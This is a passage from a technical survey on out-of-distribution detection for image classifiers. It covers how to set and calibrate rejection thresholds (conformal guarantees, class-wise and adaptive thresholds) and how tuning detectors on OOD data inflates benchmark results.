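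The problem would not have shown up in Zhou and colleagues' results, because they reported only AUROC and the equivalent of FPR95 on test data, and their fitted detector had seen neither the ID nor the OOD test queries. Their procedure becomes unsafe when someone reuses the validation scores to set a threshold. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score stores only training images, so setting the threshold on validation images avoids self-matching. If the threshold were set on training images, each image would be its own nearest neighbour.

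### How much selection alone leaks

*Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping* (Liang, Zhou and Sesia, 2023) tested the suspected leak without self-matching. Its "naive" method picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data, then uses the same data for calibration, the step that sets the cutoff. The strict alternative uses separate data for each step.

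Most of their published figures come from regression, where the cutoff determines the width of an interval that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. Across their 38 tabulated combinations of dataset, method and sample size, the naive intervals contained it between 87.6% and 91.7% of the time. The average across the tables was 89.8% for the naive method and 90.5% for separate data. The lowest figure, 87.6%, came from a setting with only 50 examples for both steps.

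They also trained a network to tell cats from the other CIFAR-10 classes and used it to flag images that were not cats. The naive method again performed much like a rigorous one. This result is weaker evidence about OOD detection because the network had seen examples of the "outliers" in training.

In theory, reusing the data could have a much larger effect. If someone picks the best of 100 checkpoints using 1,000 examples and sets a 5% threshold on the same examples, the bound only guarantees a rejection rate below about 9%, because it has to allow for the worst possible dependence between the checkpoints and the data. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so choosing among them gives less room to fit the validation set than choosing among 100 unrelated networks would.

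Liang, Zhou and Sesia also propose a way to reuse the data without breaking the guarantee:

1. Save a series of checkpoints during training.
2. For each test input, add its loss to the total loss on the held-out data, and pick the checkpoint with the lowest sum.
3. Score the test input and the held-out examples with that checkpoint, and compare the scores.

The method uses the test input in the selection in the same way as the held-out examples, so the selection favors none of them. It mainly requires storage, about 10 GB for 100 copies of a ResNet-50. A classifier's usual loss needs a label, which a new input lacks, so the classification version repeats the procedure for every possible label. The paper recommends the method where memory allows and considers naive reuse an acceptable fallback.

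### What a separate threshold set costs

Holding data out removes the leak but leaves fewer examples for the threshold, which makes it noisier. If a threshold targets a rejection rate α and comes from n fresh ID examples, the rate it actually produces on new ID inputs has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

For a 5% target, this is 2.2 points with 100 examples and 0.7 with 1,000. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the full distribution, which is $\text{Beta}(k,\,n+1-k)$ with k equal to α(n + 1) rounded down. It holds for any detector whose scores are continuous. The last column below applies it to checkpoint A, which accepts 19.6% of OOD images when its threshold is exactly right:

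| Threshold examples | Standard deviation of ID rejection rate | Middle 95% of ID rejection rates | OOD accepted at those rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 1.6% to 9.9% | 36% to 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 3.7% to 6.4% | 24% to 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% | 21% to 19% |

If a threshold is set to reject 5% of 100 in-distribution examples, it is the fifth-lowest score, so it depends on a few unusual images. Two teams using the same network but different sets of 100 examples could therefore report false-positive rates of 11% and 36% without either having made a mistake. Keeping the rejection rate between 4% and 6% with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 examples. For the same relative precision, a 1% target needs roughly five times as many examples as a 5% target.

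Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the distribution on real data. They split about 530,000 extra SVHN images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and, for each set, measured the rejection rate on all the other images. With a 10% target, the 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, find the same dependence on sample size for classifiers that decline to answer when unsure, with the error halving when the number of validation examples quadruples.

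Holding out examples for the threshold also leaves fewer for model selection, but this may matter little because the 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images in OpenOOD v1.5 are already too few to rank Szyc and colleagues' seeds reliably. If a team set aside 333 of those images for the threshold, the ID rejection rate would have a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so the small size of the threshold set is the bigger problem.

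Keeping a separate threshold set hurts results more when its examples have to come out of a small training set. In one of Liang, Zhou and Sesia's regression experiments, with 2,000 examples in total, the strict split left half of them for training instead of three quarters. Its prediction intervals were 16% wider than those from the method that reuses the data.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

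Split-conformal calibration turns a set of fresh ID scores into a threshold with a guarantee that holds for finite samples. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the scores of the threshold examples. A new input x gets a conformal p-value:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The detector rejects x if p(x) ≤ α, which is the same as using the k-th lowest of the n scores as the threshold, with k as defined above. For 100 examples and a 5% target, both this rule and the ordinary percentile use the fifth-lowest score. The two rules never differ by more than one place in the ranking.

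The guarantee holds if a new ID input and the n threshold examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it falls below the threshold with probability k/(n + 1), which is at most α. This is true regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the network is.

The conformal guarantee requires exchangeability, which a leak destroys. If a cosine score matches each threshold example with itself, those examples always rank at the top, so a new input is no longer equally likely to take every rank. A change in the mix of ID inputs, such as a higher share of birds, also breaks the assumption. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses conformal quantiles as a heuristic during training to decide where to create artificial outliers, and describes a separate calibration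 after training to restore the guarantee.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee applies only to the average over possible threshold sets. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) describes its conformal threshold as controlling the false-rejection rate "exactly" at the chosen level. The average rate equals that level, apart from rounding, but a team has only one threshold set, and the rate for that set can be anywhere in the ranges tabulated above.

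A team that wants assurance about its own threshold set can choose a lower score as its threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which picks the threshold's rank so that the error stays below the target with high probability. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a p-value cutoff with the same property. To keep ID rejection below 5% with 90% confidence, the threshold has to be the 41st-lowest of 1,000 scores instead of the 50th, or the second-lowest of 100 instead of the fifth. At the average rejection rates these ranks give, checkpoint A would accept about 22% of OOD images with 1,000 examples and 33% with 100. With fewer than 45 examples, even the lowest score doesn't give 90% confidence.

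These rules assume a target chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues provide corrections that hold for every threshold at once, and Novello and colleagues use them to compute a "conformal AUROC". They raise the estimated share of ID inputs rejected at each point of the curve enough to be 99% confident that no estimate on the curve is too low, then recompute the area. On the OpenOOD benchmarks, this usually lowers AUROC by one to two points. For CIFAR-10 with near-OOD images, AUROC falls from 90.7% to 89.7% for the nearest-neighbour score and from 87.7% to 86.6% for softmax.

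The correction affects most detectors by similar amounts, so it seldom changes their order. It is useful for certifying a particular detector, but it accounts only for sampling error in the ID data. The choice of seed or OOD images can matter far more.

Reusing one threshold set for many inputs creates another difficulty, because an unlucky set shifts every decision in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show this effect when they use Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, to check whether a batch contains any outliers. With a batch three times the size of the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. They also prove that the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs, still works with conformal p-values. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution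 Testing* (2026) develops conformal p-values further for tests on many inputs, again under exchangeability.

Combining detectors also changes the error rate. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) sets a 5% conformal threshold for each of three detectors, and one of its filters accepts an input only if all three do. The paper notes that the individual guarantees do not carry over to the combination. The filter could reject up to 15% of ID inputs, or 14.3% if the detectors erred independently.

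None of these guarantees limits the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts, because the counting argument doesn't involve OOD inputs. Checkpoints A and C from earlier would get the same threshold and the same guarantee, although C accepts nearly twice as many OOD images. A detector that scored inputs at random would also satisfy the guarantee, and it would accept about 95% of OOD inputs.

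## Setting a threshold without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will come

A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs may accept almost any share of OOD inputs. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports false-positive rates from 32% to 91% at this setting, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data in the OpenOOD benchmark. To lower that rate deliberately, a team needs examples of inputs the detector should reject, but before deployment the team can only guess what those inputs will be.

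### From ID data alone to examples of the expected type

The simplest option is to choose a threshold that accepts a fixed share of held-out in-distribution (ID) inputs, which requires no out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. This is still common; for example, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets a conformal threshold this way.

If the ID examples have labels, the ones the classifier gets wrong can substitute for OOD inputs. DeVries and Taylor (2018) tested this in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, using networks with an extra output c, a confidence between 0 and 1. During training, they mixed the correct answer into the network's prediction with weight 1 − c and added a penalty proportional to −log c. A low c therefore reduces the loss only on images that the network would probably get wrong.

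They chose the threshold with the lowest detection error, which is the average of the share of ID images rejected and the share of OOD images accepted. The OOD images came from five pooled datasets, so a single threshold had to serve them all, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue it must in practice. The table gives the detection error on CIFAR-10 with thresholds from real OOD images and from misclassified CIFAR-10 images:

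| Network | Score | Real OOD images | Misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | softmax | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| DenseNet | learned confidence | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | softmax | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| WideResNet | learned confidence | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | softmax | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| VGG13 | learned confidence | 9.1% | 10.8% |

Setting the threshold with misclassified images instead of OOD images worsens results only slightly for softmax but by 0.9 to 1.8 points for learned confidence, enough to reverse the ranking of the two scores on DenseNet. In every test, the misclassified images gave a stricter threshold than the best one for OOD images, probably because they still show familiar classes and so tend to score higher than OOD images.

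Accurate classifiers also provide few mistakes for setting the threshold. These networks got 3 to 5% of CIFAR-10 test images wrong, so 1,000 validation images would include only about 33 to 54 mistakes. The score also has to be lower for mistakes than for correct predictions. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, GRAM separated correctly classified and misclassified ID images from OOD images equally well, so it offers little basis for a threshold between correct and misclassified images. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) still uses this idea, setting a threshold for welding data where the score best separates correct predictions from errors.

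The remaining options use examples from outside the ID data. Generic ones, such as images from the internet, are easy to collect but may not resemble what arrives. Examples of the expected type fit better, but a team that has them could often add them to the training data instead. (Tuning the detector itself raises a similar problem, which Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, address using only the classifier's training data.)

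### Twenty-four monitors and nine threats

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compared these sources of data directly. Its detectors, called monitors, aim to reject the classifier's wrong predictions and accept its right ones, much as Zhu and colleagues recommend. This task differs from OOD detection, although both require rejecting images of new classes.

They used three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN), two networks for each, and four scores: softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box, which checks whether an image's features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features. That makes 24 monitors. Each faced nine threats, of which three were datasets of new classes, three were changes to the image (brightness, pixelation and blur), and three were adversarial attacks, small alterations designed to cause mistakes. Each threat took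 a turn as the target, while the other eight served as generic threats. For every monitor and target, Dang and colleagues built four threshold sets:

| Threshold set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ID | half of the ID test images |
| ID + generic | the same ID images and the eight other threats |
| ID + target | the same ID images and half of the target threat's images |
| ID + target + generic | all of these |

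They tested each threshold on the other halves of the ID and target images. The ID set includes images that the classifier gets wrong, which can substitute for out-of-distribution images, as they did for DeVries and Taylor.

To choose a threshold, they computed an objective at every possible cut-off and kept the best. Recall is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor rejects, specificity the share of right predictions that it accepts, and precision the share of its rejections that are wrong predictions. The two main objectives are

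$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},\qquad \text{g-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}}$$

Suppose five wrong predictions score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and five right ones score 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10. (The numbers are invented.) The monitor accepts scores at or above the threshold:

| Threshold | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions accepted | F1 | g-mean |
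|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| 6 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.800 | **0.800** |
| 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | **0.833** | 0.775 |
| 11 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.667 | 0 |

Choosing the threshold by F1 gives 8, while choosing it by the g-mean gives 6. At 8, the monitor catches one more mistake than at 6 but also raises one more false alarm. A monitor that rejects everything still gets a fairly high F1 score of 0.667, but its g-mean is zero.

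When most predictions in the threshold set are wrong, F1 can favor rejecting every input. If 80% are wrong, rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.89, while a threshold that catches 80% of wrong predictions and accepts 80% of right ones gives 0.86. In the experiments, thresholds chosen by plain F1 rejected every test image in 116 of 864 runs. Dang and colleagues therefore used F1 only after over-sampling, which repeats examples of the rarer kind to reduce the imbalance, and compared it with the g-mean.

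### What knowing the threat was worth

Thresholds set on ID and target images worked best under both objectives. Adding the generic threats to that set made results worse, and with those threats in the set, including the target made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the eight other threats diluting the target's influence on the threshold.

Without the target, generic threats worked better than ID data when the objective was over-sampled F1, and worse when it was the g-mean. With the better objective for each set, ID data gave a higher g-mean on the test images than generic threats (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and the two did not differ significantly on F1 (p = 0.2). Collecting generic threats therefore brought no gain on these two measures for a team that doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

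These comparisons are based on ranks and significance tests over 216 cases, so they show which option tends to win but not by how much. One case with full figures gives an idea of the possible size. It uses the Mahalanobis score on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, with an adversarial attack as the target:

| Threshold set | Objective | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
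| ID | over-sampled F1 | 97.1% | 54.9% |
| ID + generic | over-sampled F1 | 93.7% | 64.9% |
| ID + target | over-sampled F1 | 90.9% | 68.1% |
| ID | g-mean | 90.9% | 68.1% |
| ID + generic | g-mean | 61.3% | 84.3% |
| ID + target | g-mean | 87.9% | 71.3% |

AUROC is 84.8% in every row because only the threshold changes. The generic threats range from barely visible changes that cause errors to large ones that the classifier handles well, so they spread out the scores of both right and wrong predictions. Because of this spread, the threshold chosen with the g-mean missed 38.7% of the mistakes. Dang and colleagues picked this case for its large differences between threshold sets, so most other cases should vary less.

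They also tested the usual fixed rate, which sets the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions in the threshold set. Optimizing the g-mean gave better F1 and g-mean scores with all four sets, but it isn't the better choice for every system. In the case above, the g-mean threshold from ID data rejects 31.9% of correct predictions. Neither objective accounts for the consequences of a false alarm, so a team that can review only 5% of familiar inputs still needs the fixed rate.

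The results only partly apply to OOD detection, because six of the nine threats involve familiar classes and the published tests do not separate them from the three with new classes. A threshold set that works for catching mistakes on blurred or attacked images may not be the best for rejecting unfamiliar animals.

### One threshold per class

Even a fixed acceptance rate can fail if the mix of familiar inputs changes, because a single threshold rejects some classes more often than others, as in the earlier example of trucks and birds. Guarrera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each class:

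1. Group the ID validation images by the class that the classifier predicts.
2. In each group c, take the 5th percentile of the scores as the threshold $t_c$.
3. For a new image, find the predicted class and compare the score with that class's threshold.

If the detector rejects 5% of the images in each group, it rejects 5% overall, whatever the mix of groups. This holds exactly only if the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. When cats become more common, more of the images that the classifier calls dogs may be misclassified cats, which can shift the scores in the dog group.

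The table shows acceptance rates for the lowest and highest class, and average false-positive rates over many OOD datasets, all with the maximum logit:

| Classifier | Classes | ID accepted, one threshold | ID accepted, class-wise | FPR, one threshold | FPR, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet | 10 | 91.2–97.5% | 94.9–95.0% | 39% | 42% |
| Traffic-sign AlexNet | 43 | 75.9–100% | 93.3–95.0% | 33% | 35% |
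| CIFAR-100 WideResNet | 100 | 83.8–100% | 93.9–95.0% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet DenseNet | 1,000 | 72.9–100% | 90.0–94.9% | 57% | 65% |

In the worst case for a single threshold, another detector, a one-class support vector machine, accepted only 0.8% of the images in one traffic-sign class. The loss in OOD detection is eight points on ImageNet, though Guarrera and colleagues call the loss slight.

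The class-wise acceptance rates vary suspiciously little. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so rates on fresh images should have a standard deviation of at least 0.7 points from sampling alone, but theirs is 0.03. Guarrera and colleagues evidently set the thresholds on the same images that they used to measure acceptance, which largely guarantees the narrow ranges.

The formula in the previous section gives a rough estimate of how uneven rejection would be across classes on fresh data if each class had its own threshold. For CIFAR-10, setting each threshold from 1,000 examples gives an error of about 0.7 points. The real differences between classes under a single threshold are about 1.8 points, so class-wise thresholds would still help. For CIFAR-100, with 100 examples per class, the error rises to 2.2 points and the real differences are about 2.1, so class-wise thresholds would leave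 rejection about as uneven as a single threshold does.

Rare classes may have too few examples to set their own thresholds. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which applies a conformal threshold to adversarial inputs, makes the threshold infinite when the sample is too small, fewer than 19 examples for a 5% target, so the detector flags nothing. The stricter rule in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* needs at least 45 examples per class for 90% confidence, or 45,000 images for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A compromise would be to give common classes their own thresholds and pool the rest.

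Separate thresholds for each class are most useful where classes differ greatly and each has many examples. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses them on microscope images of mouse liver, where every pixel gets a score and healthy tissue and known diseases score very differently. The system labelled 0.16% of diseased tissue as healthy and 0.35% of healthy tissue as diseased. The first figure does not include cases where the system confused one disease with another.

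### Adjusting the threshold after deployment

Once a system is running, the inputs it receives can be used to set the threshold, even though they have no labels. One way is to split recent scores into two groups. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this over a sliding window of inputs, using Otsu's rule, which picks the threshold that minimizes the variance within the groups. DART, from *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses the same rule to provisionally sort each batch into ID and OOD. It then updates running averages of ID and OOD features and scores new images by their distances to both.

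These methods need no labels, but the stream has to contain enough of both kinds of input. In DART's main tests, half of each batch is OOD, and the same image corruption affects both halves. *CLIPTTA* (2025), which learns the threshold while adapting the model itself, also works on batches that mix known and unknown classes. Monitoring systems often see few OOD inputs. With checkpoint A from earlier, whose scores have means of 10 for ID and 5 for OOD, Otsu's rule would give:

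| Share of inputs that are OOD | Threshold | ID rejected | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 11% | 11% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 40% | 1% |
| 0% | 10.0 | 50% | none present |

The rule always makes two groups, even when there is only one kind of input. Adaptive detectors that add a fixed share of each batch to a memory of OOD examples fail in a similar way. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) found that when OOD inputs were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the examples in memory were ID inputs, and AUROC fell by 16 points on average.

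Keeping the old threshold was also unreliable. Across 96 combinations of data and network, a threshold set on training data to reject 10% of ID inputs rejected 19.4% of test inputs. Balachandran attributes this to drift between training and test data. Some of the excess may instead come from the fitting bias described in the previous section, since a threshold set on held-out test data rejected 10.0%.

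Balachandran's remedy, CDC, resets the threshold on an unlabelled window of recent inputs:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each input from the old ID scores. If all inputs were ID and nothing had changed, about half would have p-values above 0.5.
2. Double the shortfall from one half and add a safety margin, which gives an upper estimate $\hat\pi$ of the share of OOD inputs. If only 40% of the p-values exceed 0.5, the estimate is 20% before the margin.
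3. Set the threshold so that it rejects at most a share $\alpha(1-\hat\pi)$ of the window, less another margin.

With a target α of 10% and an estimate of 20% OOD, the detector may reject at most 8 of every 100 inputs. Even if all 8 were ID, they would be no more than 10% of the 80 or more ID inputs. But if 20 inputs are OOD, the detector catches at most 8 of them. In tests on streams with drift, CDC rejected 4.2% of ID inputs on average. At the median, it caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with full knowledge.

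CDC's guarantee requires $\hat\pi$ to be at least the true share of OOD inputs. A team can ensure this by assuming a maximum share in advance. Otherwise, the drift must make ID inputs look unfamiliar enough to offset any OOD inputs that look familiar, and nobody can check this without labels.

Balachandran also proves that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose all OOD inputs look like the most unusual share α of ID inputs. If a share π of the stream is OOD, then π + α(1 − π) of it looks unusual. An ID stream that has drifted could look identical, and there the detector may reject only α of the inputs. So it can catch at most

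$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

of the OOD inputs, or 69% for α = 10% and π = 5%.

*Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that a healthy machine's scores drift gradually while faults cause large jumps. Its method updates the threshold from recent scores but uses a second threshold to exclude extreme ones. A fault that develops slowly enough could be mistaken for drift and move the threshold with it.

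Expert labels make it possible to limit the share of OOD inputs accepted, which no threshold based on ID data alone can do. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) keep the score fixed and have experts label every rejected input plus a random sample of accepted ones. If experts find 190 OOD inputs among the rejections and two in a 20% sample of the acceptances, an estimated ten OOD inputs were accepted, and the estimated false-positive rate is 10/200, or 5%. The system adds a margin for uncertainty to this estimate and uses the lowest threshold that keeps the total within the target.

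The system starts by sending every input to the experts. Under Vishwakarma and colleagues' formula, it needs at least 18,000 labelled OOD inputs before it can accept anything automatically, given 1,000 candidate thresholds, 95% confidence and a 5% target. If 20% of inputs are OOD, experts would have to label about 90,000 inputs first. Yamada and colleagues' experiments use a smaller margin with tuned constants, which the proof does not cover.

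With that margin, the adaptive threshold kept the false-positive rate below 5% on CIFAR-10 as long as the OOD data stayed the same. Yamada and colleagues also retrained the score on the labelled inputs, which raised the share of ID inputs accepted by over 40% when they started from the energy score. When harder OOD images replaced easier ones, the false-positive rate temporarily exceeded the target. In a switch from scene photographs to CIFAR-100, the rate initially rose higher with the retrained score than with the original one, because retraining had fitted the score to the old OOD images. Using only recent labels shortens this period but widens the margin, so the system accepts fewer ID inputs.

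## Tuning a detector on out-of-distribution validation data

Many detectors have settings that someone must choose after selecting the network and before setting the threshold. ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, has two: a softmax temperature and the size of the perturbation it adds to each image. Other detectors fit a separate weight to each of hundreds of features. The usual method is to try many values and keep the ones that best separate ID images from a sample of OOD images. Tuning on this sample changes the scores themselves and so can raise AUROC, whereas the OOD examples in the previous section only helped set the threshold. If the sample comes from the same source as the OOD test images, the test result will overstate how well the detector handles inputs from unexpected sources.

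Tuning data varies in how much information it contains about the test. The test images themselves contain the most, followed by other images from the same OOD dataset, and then images from a different OOD dataset. Some detectors use no OOD images.

### Test images and others from the same dataset

Tuning a detector on the test images is hard to justify unless the aim is to give a competing method an advantage. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tune four competing detectors this way, so that any detector that still loses would also lose under a fairer protocol. The advantage can be small when a detector has few settings. Lee and Kang's own score has none, but when they added two constants and chose the best values for each network on the ImageNet test sets, mean AUROC rose only from 89.08% to 89.63%.

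Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset, which they then left out of the test. Zhang and colleagues count this as tuning on test samples, which is a little harsh because no test image was used for tuning. The settings could still fit the dataset that the test images came from.

Liang and colleagues checked whether this mattered by tuning on one dataset and testing on another. The table shows FPR95 for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN and iSUN are collections of scene photographs, which they shrank or cropped to 32 by 32 pixels.

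| Test dataset | Softmax | ODIN, tuned on the same dataset | ODIN, tuned on shrunken Tiny ImageNet | ODIN, tuned on cropped LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunken | 40.7% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 14.9% |
| LSUN, shrunken | 33.6% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| iSUN, shrunken | 37.2% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 12.6% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% | 8.1% |

Six of the seven tuning datasets led to the same settings: a temperature of 1,000 and a nudge of 0.0014. Cropped LSUN led to no nudge, which doubled the error on the shrunken photographs, though the error was still well below softmax's. The authors concluded that the choice of tuning data "appears to be unimportant".

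That conclusion depends on the datasets being alike. Three of the four in the table are shrunken photographs, and Zhang and colleagues leave the shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet out of their benchmark because visible artifacts make them too easy to detect. The best settings were very different when the OOD images were unfamiliar classes from the same source as the training images. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as OOD data, the best temperature was 1 and the best nudge 0.0002. For the photograph datasets, the same network worked best with a temperature of 1,000 and a nudge at least ten times as large. Liang and colleagues tested carried-over settings only on networks trained on CIFAR-10, so they did not measure how much this mismatch worsens detection.

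### Tuning on one dataset and testing on the others

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, made the change of dataset part of the test:

1. Train the classifier, or whatever other model the detector needs, on ID training images.
2. Pick one OOD dataset for tuning. Choose the settings and the threshold that best separate its images from ID validation images.
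3. Keep the settings and threshold fixed. For each of the other OOD datasets, measure accuracy on an equal mix of its images and ID test images.
4. Repeat with every OOD dataset as the tuning set, and average the results.

They ran each detector on 308 combinations of ID, tuning and test datasets, and compared the results with the usual test, which uses the same OOD dataset for tuning and testing. The clearest failure was a network trained to distinguish ID images from the OOD images used for tuning. It was almost perfect in the usual test, but its accuracy fell to 68% on new OOD datasets, where guessing would give 50%. If it still recognized nearly every ID image, it must have mistaken about 64% of the OOD images for ID. In general, the usual test overestimated detectors more when they had more freedom to fit the tuning data.

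In tests by Shafaei and colleagues, ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, and *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, 2020) cites this as further confirmation of ODIN's performance. The ranking supports that, but every detector tested averaged 78% accuracy or less on those images.

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, repeated the protocol with more datasets and with AUROC in place of accuracy. The Mahalanobis detector here is the elaborate version from Lee and colleagues, with a nudge and a fitted weight for each layer. The cosine detector is the authors' own and has no settings to tune. The table shows AUROC on SVHN, where "elsewhere" means the average over all the other tuning datasets:

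| Network and ID data | Softmax | ODIN, tuned on SVHN | ODIN, tuned elsewhere | Mahalanobis, tuned on SVHN | Mahalanobis, tuned elsewhere | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 95.1% | 89.8% | 98.9% | 82.9% | 99.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 91.6% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 68.9% | 96.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 98.0% | 86.7% | 97.5% |

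(The caption of the detailed results describes the listed dataset as the tuning set, but the softmax figures match those for SVHN as the test set.)

On DenseNet, the Mahalanobis detector performs much better than softmax when tuned on SVHN, but worse than softmax when tuned on other datasets. The drop in performance also depends on the network, and is only 0.7 points for the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. No tuning dataset was best for every test dataset. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on handwritten digits gave the best settings for detecting pictures of clothing, while scene photographs were among the best tuning data for detecting Tiny ImageNet.

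### OpenOOD's validation data and the choice of checkpoint

Rotating through every tuning dataset is thorough but slow. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, fixes one OOD validation set for each ID dataset:

1. Hold out some ID test images and some OOD images. For ImageNet-1K, these are 5,000 ID images and 1,763 from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs.
2. Run the detector on them with each candidate setting.
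3. Keep the setting with the best AUROC and use it on every OOD test set.

Most test sets come from a different dataset than the one used for tuning. The exceptions are Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks and OpenImage-O for the ImageNet networks, which supply images for both tuning and testing.

Which data select the checkpoint depends on the protocol and on the kind of method:

| Protocol and method | Network | What selects the checkpoint |
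|---|---|---|
| Shafaei and colleagues, detectors that use a classifier | VGG-16 or ResNet-50 | accuracy on a held-out fifth of the ID training images |
| Shafaei and colleagues, networks that reconstruct the image | autoencoder | loss on a held-out fifth of the ID training images |
| Shafaei and colleagues, direct ID-or-OOD classifier | VGG-16 or ResNet-50 | accuracy on a held-out fifth of the ID and tuning images |
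| OpenOOD v1.5, post-hoc detectors on CIFAR | ResNet-18, three runs shared by all detectors | the validation samples |
| OpenOOD v1.5, methods that change training, on CIFAR | ResNet-18, three runs per method | the validation samples |
| OpenOOD v1.5, post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K | public networks | whoever published the network |

The OpenOOD protocol mentions using both ID and OOD validation samples to choose a checkpoint, but doesn't specify whether to select by classification accuracy or AUROC. This choice has a limited effect on comparisons between post-hoc detectors because they all run on the same networks, although selecting by AUROC would still favour the detector whose scores were used to calculate it. A method that changes training has its own network, so choosing its checkpoint by AUROC on OOD images would be another way of tuning on those images. Selecting by ID accuracy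 avoids both problems, but ID accuracy is a weak guide to detection performance.

### How much of a tuned gain survives a new dataset

Lee and Kang measured the effect of knowing the dataset separately from the effect of having OOD data at all. They split the ID evaluation images into halves A and B, and each OOD dataset t into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. Then they fitted each detector under two protocols:

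| Protocol | Fitted on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Within-dataset | A and $t_a$ | B and $t_b$ |
| Hold-out | A and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets | B and $t_b$ |

Both protocols test on the same images, and neither tests on images used for fitting. Write w(t) for the AUROC under the within-dataset protocol and h(t) for the AUROC under the hold-out protocol. The inflation is the average gap over the OOD datasets T:

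$$I=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(w(t)-h(t)\big)$$

The experiments used 11 public ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets, and six CIFAR-100 architectures with six OOD datasets. Each CIFAR-100 architecture was trained with three seeds and the same 200-epoch recipe.

As a reference they needed a good score that nobody had tuned. Let $d_c(x)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to the mean of class c, computed after scaling the features to length one. With the sign changed so that higher means more familiar, their score is

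$$s(x)=\log\operatorname{Var}_c d_c(x)-\log\min_c d_c(x)$$

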